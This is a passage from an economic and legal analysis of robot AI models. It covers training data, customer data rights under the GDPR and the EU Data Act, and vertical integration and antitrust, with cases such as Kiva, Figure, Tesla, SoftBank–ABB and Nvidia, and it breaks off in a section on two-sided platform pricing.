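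Human video doesn't fully replace robot data, because it doesn't record motor commands, and ordinary video doesn't show how hard a hand is pressing. *UniWAM* (2026) describes models trained on 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, with or without an equal amount of human video. The results suggest that mixing the two hinders learning when there is little data but may help when there is a lot. If so, cheap human video helps developers that already have plenty of robot data the most.

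Simulation works well for walking. The *Physical AI* survey describes software trained on many computer-generated robot bodies that then controlled a real Unitree robot dog and a real humanoid without further training. Adding new bodies to the simulation helped much more than adding data for the same ones. Handling objects is harder to simulate. Wu and colleagues' model succeeded in 88.56% of simulated attempts in tidy scenes, but in only 16.87% on real robots. The real and simulated tasks differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of simulation alone, but a good simulated score is a poor guide to how a robot will do at work.

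A new provider can therefore start without a fleet. It probably can't make the final gains in reliability without one, because rare failures show up mainly in real work, though nobody has yet measured how much those gains depend on fleet data.

### Who may train on a customer's data?

Few legal systems treat the data machines record as anyone's property, so contracts mostly settle who may use it. Suppliers' policies differ widely. According to Sacra's *Robotics Shift to Data Flywheels*, the established robot maker ABB says it does not use customer data to develop its models. Dyna Robotics, a start-up, uses sensor data from its robots to update its models every night. Skild AI and FieldAI also train their models on data from different customers' robots. A factory that competes with its provider's other customers would have good reason to prefer ABB's policy.

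Consumer companies tend to ask for more. Bernt Børnich, chief executive of the humanoid maker 1X, told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that buyers of its home robot would have to accept that the company needs their data to improve the robot. iRobot, the maker of the Roomba robot vacuum, collected training images from people testing special versions of its machines. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that intimate pictures from those tests, including one of a woman on a toilet, had ended up in private online groups of the contract workers hired to label them. iRobot said the testers had signed agreements to send it video and other data for training.

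A similar debate over farm machinery has gone on for longer. In 2014, Deere and other companies signed principles under which farmers own the information their farms generate and companies must get farmers' consent to collect it. But owning the data means little if a farmer has to agree to the manufacturer's terms to use a tractor's main features.

A contract also can't protect a customer who doesn't know what a robot is sending. The Body Problem's *Designed In* describes research that found Unitree's G1 humanoid regularly sent audio, video, location and joint readings to servers in China without notifying its user. The essay contrasts this with Matic, an American maker of home robots that processes all its mapping data on the robot.

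When many customers' data trains a shared model, each customer has a reason to withhold its own. If 1,000 warehouses use the model, one that refuses to share keeps its data private and still gets a model that is almost as good. If all 1,000 refused, they would all have a worse model. Providers therefore include permission to use the data in their standard terms or offer a lower price in exchange, as some Chinese makers do when they rent out household robots cheaply. A large fleet owner with varied sites can ask for more, perhaps a lower licence fee or a copy of the model trained on its recordings.

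### What happened to iRobot's maps

iRobot had one of the largest collections of robot data in the world. According to The Body Problem, it had sold more than 50 million devices, and its vacuums had stored detailed home maps in the cloud since 2018. In 2017, according to CE Pro's *iRobot Bankruptcy Sees Ownership of Robotics Pioneer Handed Over to Supplier*, it had considered sharing the maps with other manufacturers to improve home automation.

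iRobot's maps of its customers' homes did not save it from bankruptcy. Amazon agreed to buy the company for $1.7 billion in 2022, but gave up after the European Union signalled that it objected, and paid a $94 million termination fee, WBUR (2025) reports. iRobot's value fell from $3.56 billion in 2021 to about $140 million, according to Fortune (2025), although it still had 42% of the American market for robot vacuums. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, and Picea, its lender and the Chinese manufacturer of most of its products, took it over. A floor plan raises switching costs only slightly, because a new vacuum can map a home in one or two runs. Rival makers could also build good navigation without iRobot's maps.

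iRobot (2026) announced in January that Picea had bought all of its shares. The maps therefore stayed with iRobot while the company's owner changed. The same announcement introduced iRobot Safe, an American subsidiary set up to protect customers' data. Android Authority's *What to expect next for your Roomba (and its data)* (2026) describes it as under US control, and TechRadar's *The iRobot takeover is complete* reports that the safeguards also cover Europeans' data. The Body Problem maintains that the data now flows to a Chinese company. That contradicts iRobot's account, and the essay offers no evidence of an actual transfer. Even so, iRobot's customers never had a say in who would own the company that holds their maps. A right to take a copy elsewhere would not have given them one, because iRobot would still have its own copy. A right to have the data deleted would have been more useful.

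### What GDPR Article 20 covers

The best-known legal right to move data is Article 20 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The right belongs to the data subject, the living person whom the data concerns, and covers personal data that person has provided to a controller, the organization that decides how and why to use the data. It applies only if the controller processes the data by automated means and its legal ground for doing so is the person's consent or a contract with them.

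The person can demand the data they "provided" in a "structured, commonly used and machine-readable format" and pass it to another controller. The first controller must send it directly if that is technically feasible, but it doesn't have to adopt a compatible system. The transfer must not harm the rights of other people. European regulators interpret "provided" to include data that a device observes, such as the heart rate recorded by a fitness tracker, but not conclusions a company draws from that data.

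A household could use the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR to get at least some of a home robot's recordings, but it is less clear whether a finished map counts as data the household provided. A warehouse company can't use the right, because a company is not a data subject and the force on a gripper is not information about a person. Workers have rights over camera images in which they appear, but Article 20 doesn't cover those images when the employer relies on its legitimate interests, as it usually does, rather than on consent or a contract. The right also doesn't cover a trained model's weights, because they are not data that anybody provided.

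The EU may soon give developers a clearer way to train on personal data without consent. According to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), governments want the GDPR to state that developers may use personal data for AI on the ground of legitimate interests. Training on that ground alone wouldn't trigger the Article 20 right to move data. But a robot company would often hold the same recordings under its contract with the household, and the right would still apply to those.

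### The EU Data Act

The EU's Data Act is much more useful to a robot owner because it covers companies and data that isn't about people. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) notes that it has applied since 12 September 2025 to connected products, which are devices that collect data about their use or surroundings and can communicate it. A robot is a clear example. The user, who may own, rent or lease the machine, can demand the data that the supplier can readily obtain from it. The supplier must provide the data free and at the same quality it has itself, continuously and in real time where that is relevant and technically feasible. The user can also tell the supplier to send the data to another company, which may have to pay reasonable compensation.

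Suppliers also need a contract with the user before they can use non-personal data from the product, so a European factory has a legal basis to refuse to let a robot maker train on its machine logs. But the factory still has to notice any contract clause that allows this and have enough bargaining power to remove it.

Four limits matter for robots:

- The Act covers raw and lightly processed data, but not information that a company derives with substantial investment, especially through proprietary algorithms. Model weights fall outside it.
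- Products made by small firms are largely exempt, which leaves out many robot start-ups.
- The recipient may not use the data to develop a competing connected product. A customer that moves to another integrated firm can take its logs along, but that firm can't use them to build a better robot.
- Firms that the EU has designated as gatekeepers under its rules for large digital platforms can't receive the data. Google's parent company is one of them, so a customer can't use the Act to move its data to Gemini Robotics.

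Suppliers can also refuse to share data to protect trade secrets. Under the current test, set out by the Council of the EU (2026), a supplier must show for each request that serious economic damage is highly likely despite all the protective measures the recipient could take. It must also notify the national authority.

This test is now in dispute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the Data Act, the GDPR and other laws. Hogan Lovells' *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act* explains that companies could also refuse to share data if this carried a high risk of leaking trade secrets, particularly to countries with weaker protection. An American robot maker might use this ground to stop a European customer from sending its logs to a Chinese model provider. Germany, France, Italy and several other countries wanted still stronger protection, according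 to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Czechia warned that wide exemptions would undermine the Act's main principles. A draft opinion from the European Parliament (2026) would also keep refusal as a last resort.

None of these changes is law yet. The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two must then negotiate a common text. Until they do, the Data Act's original rules apply.

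### What a robot customer would need to move

| What the customer has | What it saves the new supplier | GDPR Article 20 | Data Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maps of the building | Hours of mapping, or days in a large hospital | Perhaps, for a private home | Uncertain, since the supplier may call a finished map derived data |
| Demonstrations (recordings of people steering the robot) | Making the recordings again | Rarely | Probably, if the supplier stores them |
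| Logs of faults, forces and corrections | Part of the tuning | Not for a company | Yes, if the supplier can readily obtain them |
| Fine-tuned weights | The fine-tuning itself | No | No |

Moving the demonstrations wouldn't save much at a typical site. An owner with 20 robots doing five tasks would spend about $2,500 on new recordings, out of roughly $95,700 to change model. Logs could be worth far more after years of use. For example, if the old model succeeds 99.5% of the time at a site and a new one starts at 96%, the new model at first costs an extra $4.20 per robot per hour, at 120 items an hour and $1 a failure. If that gap closes evenly over six months, or 1,000 working hours, the 20 robots lose $42,000. Logs that halved the recovery time would save $21,000.

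Fine-tuned weights are the hardest thing to move because they contain the provider's original model, along with what it learned from other customers. Some providers store the fine-tuning as a small separate file of adjustments, which is useless without the original model. Customers can keep the complete fine-tuned model if they started with an open-weight model or if their contract promises them a copy. Other customers would have to take their recordings and train again.

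These remedies all address switching costs, which come from within-user learning. They hardly affect a lead that comes from pooled data, because a customer that leaves takes one site's records with it, while the old provider keeps its copy and the records of every other site.

### Does portability work elsewhere?

Number portability, which lets people keep their telephone number when they change network, is the best-studied case. The economist Minjung Park found that after it began for American mobile phones in November 2003, prices fell by 0.97% for the plans with the fewest minutes, 4.84% for medium plans and 6.81% for the largest ones. Prices fell most for heavy users, who probably had the most to lose from changing their number. Daegon Cho, Pedro Ferreira and Rahul Telang studied 15 EU countries and estimated that portability cut prices by at least 7.9%.

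A right to move data helps more when customers can switch quickly. The economist Sean Lyons compared countries and found that letting people keep their phone numbers when they changed carriers lowered prices and increased switching where the transfer took five days or less, but not where it took longer. A robot customer that gets its logs promptly but needs four weeks to fine-tune and test a new model is in the slower group.

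Portability doesn't always help small firms. In Hong Kong, Mengze Shi, Jeongwen Chiang and Byong-Duk Rhee found that prices fell after number portability began, but the market became more concentrated. Large networks offered cheap calls between their own customers, which gave people who could now switch freely a reason to choose them. Robot users might likewise switch to the provider with the most data if it had the best model.

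Article 20 has had less visible effect. Janis Wong and Tristan Henderson sent 230 requests to a wide range of organizations and received files in many formats, not all of which met the legal requirement. Emmanuel Syrmoudis and colleagues examined 182 online services and found that the most popular ones offered fuller exports and more ways to import data than smaller ones. They attributed this to the lack of a system for moving data directly between services. People who download an archive that no other service can read have little reason to switch.

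Open banking in Britain did include such a system. From 2018 the largest banks had to let customers share account data with other approved companies through a standard software connection. By July 2025 about 15 million people and businesses were using it. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the largest banks' share of personal current accounts fell from 68% in 2018 to 64% in 2021, while digital challengers' share grew from 1% to 8%. App-only banks were already growing for other reasons, so open banking doesn't explain the whole shift. Many people use it to see several accounts in one place or to pay bills, without leaving their bank.

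Robot data is harder to reuse elsewhere than a phone number or a bank payment record, because each log is specific to the joints, cameras and control rate of one kind of robot. A common file format would therefore most help an owner that keeps its robots and changes only the model. An owner that also changed its robots would find its old data less useful.

### Trade secrets, privacy and incentives

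Robot makers object that logs can reveal trade secrets. The record of how hard each motor pushed at each moment shows how the controller works. Logs may also let a competitor train a model to copy the existing one, since robot models are usually trained on examples of what a robot saw and what it did next. The concern is reasonable, but it applies to some data more than others. A customer could receive camera images, positions and the outcome of each attempt, while the supplier withheld its controller's internal signals. The Data Act's ban on developing competing products helps makers of robot bodies. It seems to help independent model providers less, because a model sold without a robot may not count as a connected product.

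The privacy objection is strongest in homes and hospitals. Every transfer creates another copy of recordings that may show patients, visitors or children, and the new supplier may guard them less carefully than the old one. A household can accept that risk for itself, but not for its guests. Blurring faces before a transfer solves part of the problem and usually sacrifices little training value, since a robot seldom needs to know who is in the room. Data that stays with the old supplier may not be safe either. The Body Problem describes how two researchers found a hidden connection in Unitree's Go1 robot dog that let outsiders watch through the cameras of about 1,900 machines.

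Providers also argue that they will invest less in collecting data if they have to share it. Hagiu and Wright find some support for this. In their model, firms subsidize early customers to gain data, so a firm that expects to share the data with rivals offers smaller subsidies, and customers can end up worse off. Such a rule might end cheap rentals of household robots. But this argument applies to an order to share pooled data. If customers had a right to take only their own records, the provider would still have its pooled data, and so most of its reason to offer the subsidy.

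In their model, the market picks the better firm without a regulator's help unless customers have to guess what others will do. The model also assumes that the losing firm stays in business at no cost, ready to return if the winner charges too much. But a provider of robot models has to keep paying for training even while it has no customers, so it would probably leave. Without that rival, the winner could charge more than the model predicts. That strengthens the case for forcing a dominant provider to share pooled data, but a regulator would have to order this before its rivals left.

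## When does one firm gain by controlling both the robots and the model?

A model provider with no rivals left may gain nothing by buying the robots as well. In the robot-hour example, it charges competing fleets $45 an hour, customers pay $55, and it makes $2,025 a day. If it buys a fleet and stops licensing the model to anyone else, its best price to customers is still $55 an hour, and it still makes $2,025 a day.

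This is the one-monopoly-profit argument, which Aaron Director and other University of Chicago scholars developed in the 1950s. At the time, American courts tended to assume that a monopolist entering a neighbouring business was seeking a second monopoly. Customers care about the total price of an hour of work, and a total of $55 earns the most profit. A provider that already collects all of that profit gains nothing by moving part of the charge from the model to the robot.

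By the same logic, the provider should welcome fleets that are better than its own. If competing fleets could run robots for $5 an hour instead of $10, the provider would raise its fee to $47.50 and make $2,256 a day. Shutting them out in favour of its own $10 fleet would cost it $231 a day.

So a provider that takes over the robots, or refuses to let other owners' robots use its model, either expects to run the business better or is in a situation the argument doesn't cover. The argument assumes that fleets compete until they make no profit, that their robots are useless without this provider's model, and that the provider's monopoly is permanent.

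### Merging two monopolists

If a lone fleet owner and a lone model provider merge, the double mark-up disappears, so the price falls from $70 to $55 and their joint profit rises from $1,800 to $2,025. A contract with a lump-sum fee would do the same, so a merger is worthwhile only when such a contract is hard to enforce or when the fleet owner can't risk owing a fixed fee in a bad year.

The US government accepted this reasoning even in a merger that it tried to stop. When AT&T, which sold television subscriptions, agreed to buy the channel owner Time Warner, the government's economist, Carl Shapiro, estimated that ending the double mark-up would save AT&T's subscribers about $350 million a year. But the government worried that the merger would let Time Warner hold out for higher fees from other television companies, because some viewers of any company that dropped Time Warner's channels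 would move to AT&T.

A model provider that buys a fleet gets the same advantage over other fleets. Suppose a licence creates $600 a day in joint profit, which the provider and an independent fleet owner split equally. The provider then buys a fleet that would earn $200 a day from the independent's customers if licence talks failed. Under Nash's bargaining rule, the provider now gets that $200 plus half of the remaining $400, so its fee rises from $300 to $400 a day with no change in the model.

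In June 2018, a federal judge found the government's forecast of higher prices unconvincing, and AT&T's merger with Time Warner went ahead. AT&T gave up Time Warner's channels in 2022.

### Starving a rival of customers

The economist Michael Whinston showed in 1990 that tying can be profitable if the rival has fixed costs and its product has other uses. Suppose a provider has the only model fit for hospitals in a city where several models can run warehouse robots. The provider owns a robot fleet, and so does one rival. Each fleet has fixed costs of $600 a day for its depot and technicians. The rival makes $400 a day in hospitals, using the provider's model, and $500 in warehouses, so it has $300 left after fixed costs.

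The provider then limits the hospital model to its own robots. The rival's income falls to $500, which doesn't cover its depot costs, so it closes. If warehouses buy 100 − P hours a day at a price of P dollars an hour, the provider can now raise that price from about $23 to $55, which increases its warehouse income from $500 to $2,025 a day.

Trying to drive out a rival is profitable only if the rival leaves and nobody replaces it. Robot fleets are a poor target because a large, dense fleet runs only about 70 cents an hour more cheaply than a small one, and at a price of $55 an hour a newcomer would soon buy robots. Model training has much higher fixed costs. If a robot maker switched 30,000 of a provider's 50,000 robots to its own model, a provider that spends $200 million a year on training would have to raise its fee for the other 20,000 from $2.20 an hour to $5.20. The provider might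 not survive, and its remaining customers might then have to license from the robot maker.

### Stopping a customer from becoming a competitor

Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman (2002) added a motive that appears only over several years, with Microsoft and Netscape in mind. Netscape's browser ran on Windows, but programmers could have written software for the browser instead, which would have made Windows less necessary.

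A robot fleet owner could learn enough to train its own model. Suppose a newcomer must spend $300,000 to set up a fleet and $400,000 to train a model. It would earn $250,000 in its first year using the established provider's model, and $500,000 in its second from its fleet and its own model together. The total of $750,000 exceeds its costs of $700,000, so it enters. If the provider refuses to license the model in the first year, the newcomer can expect only $500,000 and stays out of both businesses. The provider loses a year of licence fees from one customer but keeps a monopoly worth about $739,000 a year.

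The difficulty with this theory is that the provider has to guess which customers will become competitors, and would turn away many that never do.

### Squeezing independent inventors

Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz (2000) studied a monopolist in one part of a system that also competes in the other part, where independent firms innovate. Suppose one fleet owner finds a way to cut running costs from $10 an hour to $4. Its competitors still charge $10, so it can charge slightly less, sell all 45 hours and make nearly $270 a day before research costs. The research would be worth doing if it cost $200 a day.

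Now the model provider develops a fleet that runs for $6 an hour and offers robot time at that price. The inventor has to match it and keeps $2 an hour on 47 hours, or $94 a day. If the inventor had foreseen this, it would have skipped the research. The provider raises its model fee from $45 to $47 an hour and makes $2,209 a day. That is $184 a day more than before, even if its own fleet never serves a customer because the inventor's is cheaper to run.

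With the squeeze, customers pay $53 instead of $55, which is healthy competition in the short run. The harm comes later, when independent fleet owners no longer attempt some inventions. The squeeze also complicates the idea that a monopolist should welcome better fleets. The provider wants fleets to improve but also wants them to sell at cost, and it can't fully achieve both.

### What a single firm can do better

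A firm can profit from controlling both the robots and the model without shutting anyone out. In the earlier example, a separate model provider would not spend $200 a day on a better model, because it would gain only $124. A firm that owned both the robots and the model would gain $279, so it would make the improvement.

A firm that controls both the robot and the model can improve them together. If a robot often grips objects badly, its engineers can add a pressure sensor to the fingers and train the model to use it, or move a camera instead of retraining the model. Separate firms have to negotiate each change, and the robot maker may not want to add a part that helps one supplier's model. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, Nvidia's model had an edge on a familiar robot, which suggests how much a close fit between robot and model currently helps.

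Safety is another reason for one firm to control both. When a robot hits somebody, the cause could be a worn gear, a bad instruction from the model or a mismatch between them. New EU product-liability rules cover products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treat software as a product, so an injured person can claim against the maker of the robot's body for a fault in a model the maker bought from another firm. The model provider can promise to reimburse the maker, but a start-up without revenue may not be able to pay. A firm that makes both the body and the model can inspect and fix the model itself, and is responsible for faults in either.

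An integrated firm can also send recordings of every failure to the engineers who train the model without first negotiating who may use them. No supplier can demand better terms after the firm has invested in robots, so it would buy the machines that the separate fleet owner in the scarce-robot example was afraid to buy.

The main disadvantage of integration is that the firm has to use its own body and its own model. If three firms make bodies and three make models, all equally good on average, a firm that makes both has a one-in-three chance of making the best body, the same chance of making the best model, and a one-in-nine chance of making both. Customers who mix suppliers can have the best of each, provided the body and model work together. The disadvantage is smaller once the products are all about equally good, and larger while models improve every few months.

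### Amazon and Kiva

Amazon paid $775 million for Kiva Systems in March 2012. Kiva's low, wheeled robots slid under shelving units and carried them to workers, who no longer had to walk the aisles. Staples, Walgreens and Gap were among its customers. After the purchase, Amazon stopped seeking outside business for Kiva and let the existing contracts run out. In 2015 it renamed the company Amazon Robotics.

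The withdrawal hurt Amazon's competitors, which couldn't buy an equivalent for several years. Deutsche Bank's analysts estimated in 2016 that the robots cut an Amazon warehouse's operating costs by about 20%. But Quiet Logistics, a Massachusetts warehouse operator that had relied on Kiva's machines, developed its own, and that project became Locus Robotics. Former Kiva managers founded 6 River Systems in 2015, and the e-commerce company Shopify bought it four years later for $450 million. Geek+ and other Chinese makers also entered, and retailers ended up with more suppliers than they had in 2012.

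Whinston's conditions did not hold when Amazon bought Kiva. Designing a warehouse robot costs far less than training a leading model, and Kiva's former customers were eager to pay for a replacement. The purchase still made sense for Amazon, which got the robots first and removed the risk that another retailer would buy Kiva and cut Amazon off.

Amazon has since trained a model, DeepFleet, to direct traffic among its robots. The company announced the model together with its millionth robot in June 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Amazon expected DeepFleet to cut the robots' travel time by 10%. It keeps the model for its own warehouses, so its gain from integration comes as lower costs in retailing, where it already has scale, and would not show up in licence fees.

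### Figure and Tesla

In February 2024 Figure AI, a California maker of humanoid robots, raised $675 million at a valuation of $2.6 billion from investors including OpenAI. Figure and OpenAI also agreed to develop AI models for Figure's robots. A year later Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, ended the agreement, arguing that a company can't outsource its robots' AI for the same reason that it can't outsource their hardware. Two weeks after that, Figure presented its own model, Helix. In September 2025 investors valued the company at $39 billion.

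The valuation shows what investors expected, and valuations rose for many humanoid makers in that period. OpenAI's famous model and its share in Figure did not give it enough bargaining power to keep Figure as a customer, because language skills turned out to be the easily replaced part of a robot. Figure now competes in robot models, as Carlton and Waldman's theory would lead a supplier to fear. OpenAI is also moving towards Figure's business, and 凤凰网 reports that it is hiring people to develop robot parts.

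Tesla never relied on a partner for Optimus. It designs the body, the onboard chip and the AI model, and it plans to be one of its own first customers. It can share cameras, training computers and engineers with its driver-assistance software, which spreads some of the cost. Tesla had aimed to build about 5,000 robots in 2025 but fell far short. In January 2026 Elon Musk told investors that Optimus was still in research and development and not yet doing material work in Tesla's factories. At the same time, Tesla said it would end production of two car models in California to make room for a line that could eventually build a million robots a year.

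In 2025 Figure and Tesla together shipped far fewer humanoids than Unitree, which mainly sells bodies for others to program. This is partly because Figure and Tesla are attempting harder work, but a company that makes every part itself also has to wait for the part that takes longest.

### SoftBank and ABB's robot business

A firm can also enter both businesses by buying or investing in other companies. In October 2025 the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to buy the robot business of ABB, one of the world's largest makers of industrial arms. SoftBank's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) gives the price as $5.375 billion and says SoftBank will combine the business with its existing robot investments. These include the model developer Skild AI and the warehouse-automation firms AutoStore and Berkshire Grey.

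ABB's robot business had sales of $2.28 billion in 2024, hardly more than in 2022, and an operating profit of $277 million. To earn 10% a year on the purchase price, SoftBank would have to nearly double that profit. The extra profit would have to come from better or cheaper robots, because SoftBank couldn't get it by removing a double mark-up. ABB competes with FANUC, Yaskawa and KUKA, and Skild competes with Physical Intelligence, Google and free models from Nvidia, so neither has much of a monopoly margin to remove.

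Politics may decide whether one firm can control both the robots and the model, because a government with a large robot market can block a merger between two foreign firms, whatever its economic merits. EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* reports that China's office for reviewing foreign investment prohibited the purchase within China, and that SoftBank received notice on 4 November 2026. ABB and SoftBank said they were still discussing the deal. The Financial Times reported that the Chinese authorities intended to block the whole sale. In April, China had used the same review to undo a foreign purchase of Manus, an AI company that had said it was joining Meta.

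Owning stakes in both a robot maker and a model developer doesn't guarantee that the robots will use that developer's model either. SoftBank also has a stake in Agile Robots, a Munich company whose new humanoid runs on Nvidia's model rather than Skild's.

### Nvidia and "orchestration power"

That humanoid is one of the tools Nvidia uses to influence many robots without making or owning them. Rojas (2026), in *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design*, reports that the company expanded its Isaac development platform in October. Isaac now includes simulation software, training data, the GR00T robot models, a system for running them on the robot and a humanoid design that other makers can copy. In June Nvidia had offered university laboratories a version of the design built on Unitree's hardware. ABB, KUKA, Universal Robots and NEURA Robotics are among the companies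 building on the platform.

Nvidia has also started to sell software for managing fleets. ABI Research calls this a significant step because Nvidia's earlier robot products dealt with one machine at a time, while much of the value lies in improving a whole workflow.

The law article *Who Controls Physical AI?* (2026) uses Nvidia to illustrate what it calls orchestration power. By this it means control over the interfaces and coordination layers through which AI becomes physical action. A firm can have such control without owning robots or a leading model. The article identifies four sources of it:

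- interfaces between robot makers and the factories that use their machines
- software agents from foundation-model companies that coordinate robots
- open-weight robot models that many developers use as a common base
- development environments that combine computing, simulation, models and deployment tools, as Nvidia's does

Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so its publisher's influence comes from the next version. Developers who have built their tools around GR00T will want its successor, and they will buy the chips on which it runs best. They can change the model more easily than the chip it runs on.

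Open Legal Blog Archive's *Stack Wars* (2026) argues that Nvidia's market power, if that is the right term, lies in making it rational for neighbouring firms to coordinate around it. A predictable product schedule helps, and Nvidia's partners may simply find the arrangement convenient. The one-monopoly-profit argument also applies. Nvidia has little reason to shut out robot makers, since every robot built on its tools can help to sell its chips. But it would have a reason to act against a robot model that ran just as well on a competitor's chips.

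### Small stakes and contracts

DeepSeek, an AI developer, has an even looser link with Unitree. It bought shares worth 140.8 million yuan (about $20.8 million) when Unitree went public in August 2026. China Economic Review's *Unitree Robotics prices Shanghai IPO as RMB 61 BN* (2026) reports that DeepSeek received 2.31% of the shares on offer and must hold them for three years. The offer covered a tenth of Unitree, so DeepSeek owns about 0.23%. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, still controls 65% of the votes.

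A model provider's stake in the fleet owner can in theory shrink the double mark-up, because a higher fee then reduces the provider's own share of the fleet owner's profit. In the example with two monopolists, where the provider charges $30 an hour, a 30% stake would make it lower its fee by $4.50 if the fleet owner's price stayed the same. A 0.23% stake would make it lower the fee by about 3 cents.

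The agreement that came with DeepSeek's shares in Unitree matters more than the shares themselves. According to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek投资宇树科技1.4亿元* (2026), Unitree will give DeepSeek priority when it buys model training, DeepSeek will give Unitree priority when it buys robots, and the two will develop models for humanoids together. DeepSeek gains robots and data about the physical world, which it lacks, and Unitree gets help with its robot model, which is its weak point. Unitree can still use other models, since the agreement gives DeepSeek only priority. DeepSeek has also invested in a second robot company, Grid Robotics.

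Amazon used a contract to get most of what it would have gained by acquiring Covariant, a developer of AI models for warehouse robots. In August 2024 it hired Covariant's three founders and about a quarter of its staff, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. Covariant stayed a separate company. A whistleblower's complaint, which The Washington Post reported in 2025, alleged that Amazon structured the deal to avoid a merger review.

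American merger law mostly examines purchases of shares and assets. Some legal scholars want it to also cover contracts that give one firm effective control over another, since these can affect competitors in the same way. Other rules already cover such contracts, but usually only after they take effect. For example, American Airlines and JetBlue formed an alliance to coordinate schedules and share revenue without merging. The Justice Department sued, but did not win until 2023, more than two years after the alliance began.

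Barnett (2026) defends partnerships of this kind in generative AI as a sensible division of labour. Large platforms supply money and computing, small developers supply inventive skill, and most developers work with several platforms at once. DeepSeek's agreement fits that description, but Covariant's fits it less well, because a licence to old models is worth less to the next customer once the people who made them have left.

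### Is existing antitrust law enough?

*Who Controls Physical AI?* concludes that existing antitrust rules can handle many of the problems without a new offence of holding orchestration power. It cites the rules on monopolization, refusals to deal, discriminatory access, exclusive contracts and tying. It also warns against mistaking technical integration that improves safety or performance for exclusion.

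The conclusion is sound where a dominant firm excludes rivals by contract. If the hospital-model provider made each hospital promise to use only its robots in warehouses too, courts would know how to judge the tie. The conclusion is weaker where the provider keeps the model to itself, because American courts rarely make a firm supply its rivals. The best-known exception, *Aspen Skiing* (1985), concerned a ski company that ended a joint lift ticket after years of selling it with a competitor. A fleet owner may therefore have a case if it loses a licence it has long held, but hardly any if it never had one. A provider that expects to be dominant is legally safer if it never licenses its model, even though a regulator would want it to.

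Carlton and Waldman's newcomer is even harder to protect, because it never enters the market and so leaves little evidence. In 2023 a judge refused to stop Meta from buying the maker of a virtual-reality fitness app. The Federal Trade Commission had argued that Meta would otherwise have entered that market itself. The judge accepted that such a theory could succeed, but found no reasonable probability that Meta would have entered.

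The squeeze on inventors falls almost entirely outside American monopolization law. In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a firm with no duty to supply its rivals may leave them too thin a margin, as long as its own retail price isn't unlawfully low. The provider in the example meets that condition because it offers robot time at $6 an hour, exactly its cost. European law is stricter. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a dominant firm's margin squeeze can be illegal even if the firm had no duty to supply.

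Several writers want to go beyond existing law. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* examines refusals to deal, exclusive dealing and tying, and proposes reforming antitrust law to keep the market competitive. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues for rules set in advance. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, add that it is far easier to keep a market open to challengers than to reopen it. But they also describe a competitive AI market as one where no firm works in more than one layer. A rule based on that standard would bar Figure and Tesla from controlling both robots and models, though neither firm dominates a market yet.

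*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes narrower rules for companies that run AI models for others. Once evidence shows that such a company has become a gatekeeper, it would have to give all customers equal service quality, explain how it routes their requests and license on non-discriminatory terms. These rules would help a fleet owner whose hosted model slows down whenever the provider's own robots are busy, but not the inventor left with $94 a day, who pays the same fee as everyone else.

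## When is a robot platform a two-sided market?

Some robot firms are trying to serve two groups of customers at once, such as robot owners and the programmers who write software for robots, or robot owners and households that want their kitchens cleaned. A firm that connects two groups like this is a platform. It may charge one group a high fee and pay the other to join, which would look odd in an ordinary market but can make sense here. Many firms call themselves platforms, though, so it helps to have a test.

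Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, call a market two-sided if the volume of business changes when the platform splits the same total charge differently between the two groups. Otherwise, the market is one-sided.

### Three arrangements

Leasing robots to a warehouse through a broker fails the test. Suppose the broker takes $500 a month for each robot. If the broker bills the warehouse, the rent is $8,000 and the warehouse pays $8,500 in all. If the broker bills the robots' owner, the rent is $8,500 and the owner keeps $8,000. The warehouse leases the same number of robots either way. Similarly, it doesn't matter whether the shop or the customer has to pay a sales tax, because the price adjusts.

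An app that matches robot owners with jobs is a two-sided market if it sets both the customer's price and the owner's pay, as ride-hailing apps do. Suppose customers want 100 − P hours a day at a price of P dollars an hour, owners offer W hours a day at pay of W dollars an hour, and the app always keeps $6 an hour. At a price of $53 and pay of $47, customers want 47 hours and owners offer 47. At $60 and $54, customers want only 40 hours. At $46 and $40, customers want 54 hours but owners offer only 40. Both changes cut the hours worked from 47 to 40, though the app's fee stays the same. If owners set their own prices, they could raise them to cover a larger fee, so how the app split its fee between owners and customers would matter much less.

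A store that sells robot skills (programs for particular jobs) by outside developers is also a two-sided market, mainly because of the fees for joining. The split of a commission on each sale may make no difference, since a developer can add the commission to the price of the skill. But a developer who buys a $1,000 programming kit pays before meeting any customer, and robot owners have no reason to reimburse that money later. If the store charged developers less to join and owners more, it would have more developers and fewer owners. Rochet and Tirole note that a platform can also stop sellers from adding a commission to their prices by fixing those prices, as Apple did when it sold every iPod song for 99 cents.

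### Armstrong's pricing rule

Armstrong (2005), in *Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analyzes how a platform should set its fees, starting with one that has no competitors. The best fee for a group is the cost of serving one more member, minus the value that the member brings to the other group, plus the usual monopoly mark-up. For group 1, this is

p₁ = c₁ − b₂n₂ + n₁/s₁

Here c₁ is the cost of serving one member of group 1, b₂ is what each member of group 2 gains from one more member of group 1, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The mark-up depends on s₁, the number of members that group 1 loses when its fee rises by $1.

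Suppose a skill store has no costs and the numbers of owners and developers who join are

Owners: n₁ = 60 + n₂ − p₁

Developers: n₂ = −p₂

Each extra developer makes the store worth $1 more per month to every owner. Developers gain nothing from owners, so they join only if the store pays them. The table shows the best fee for the store to charge owners at several levels of payment to developers.

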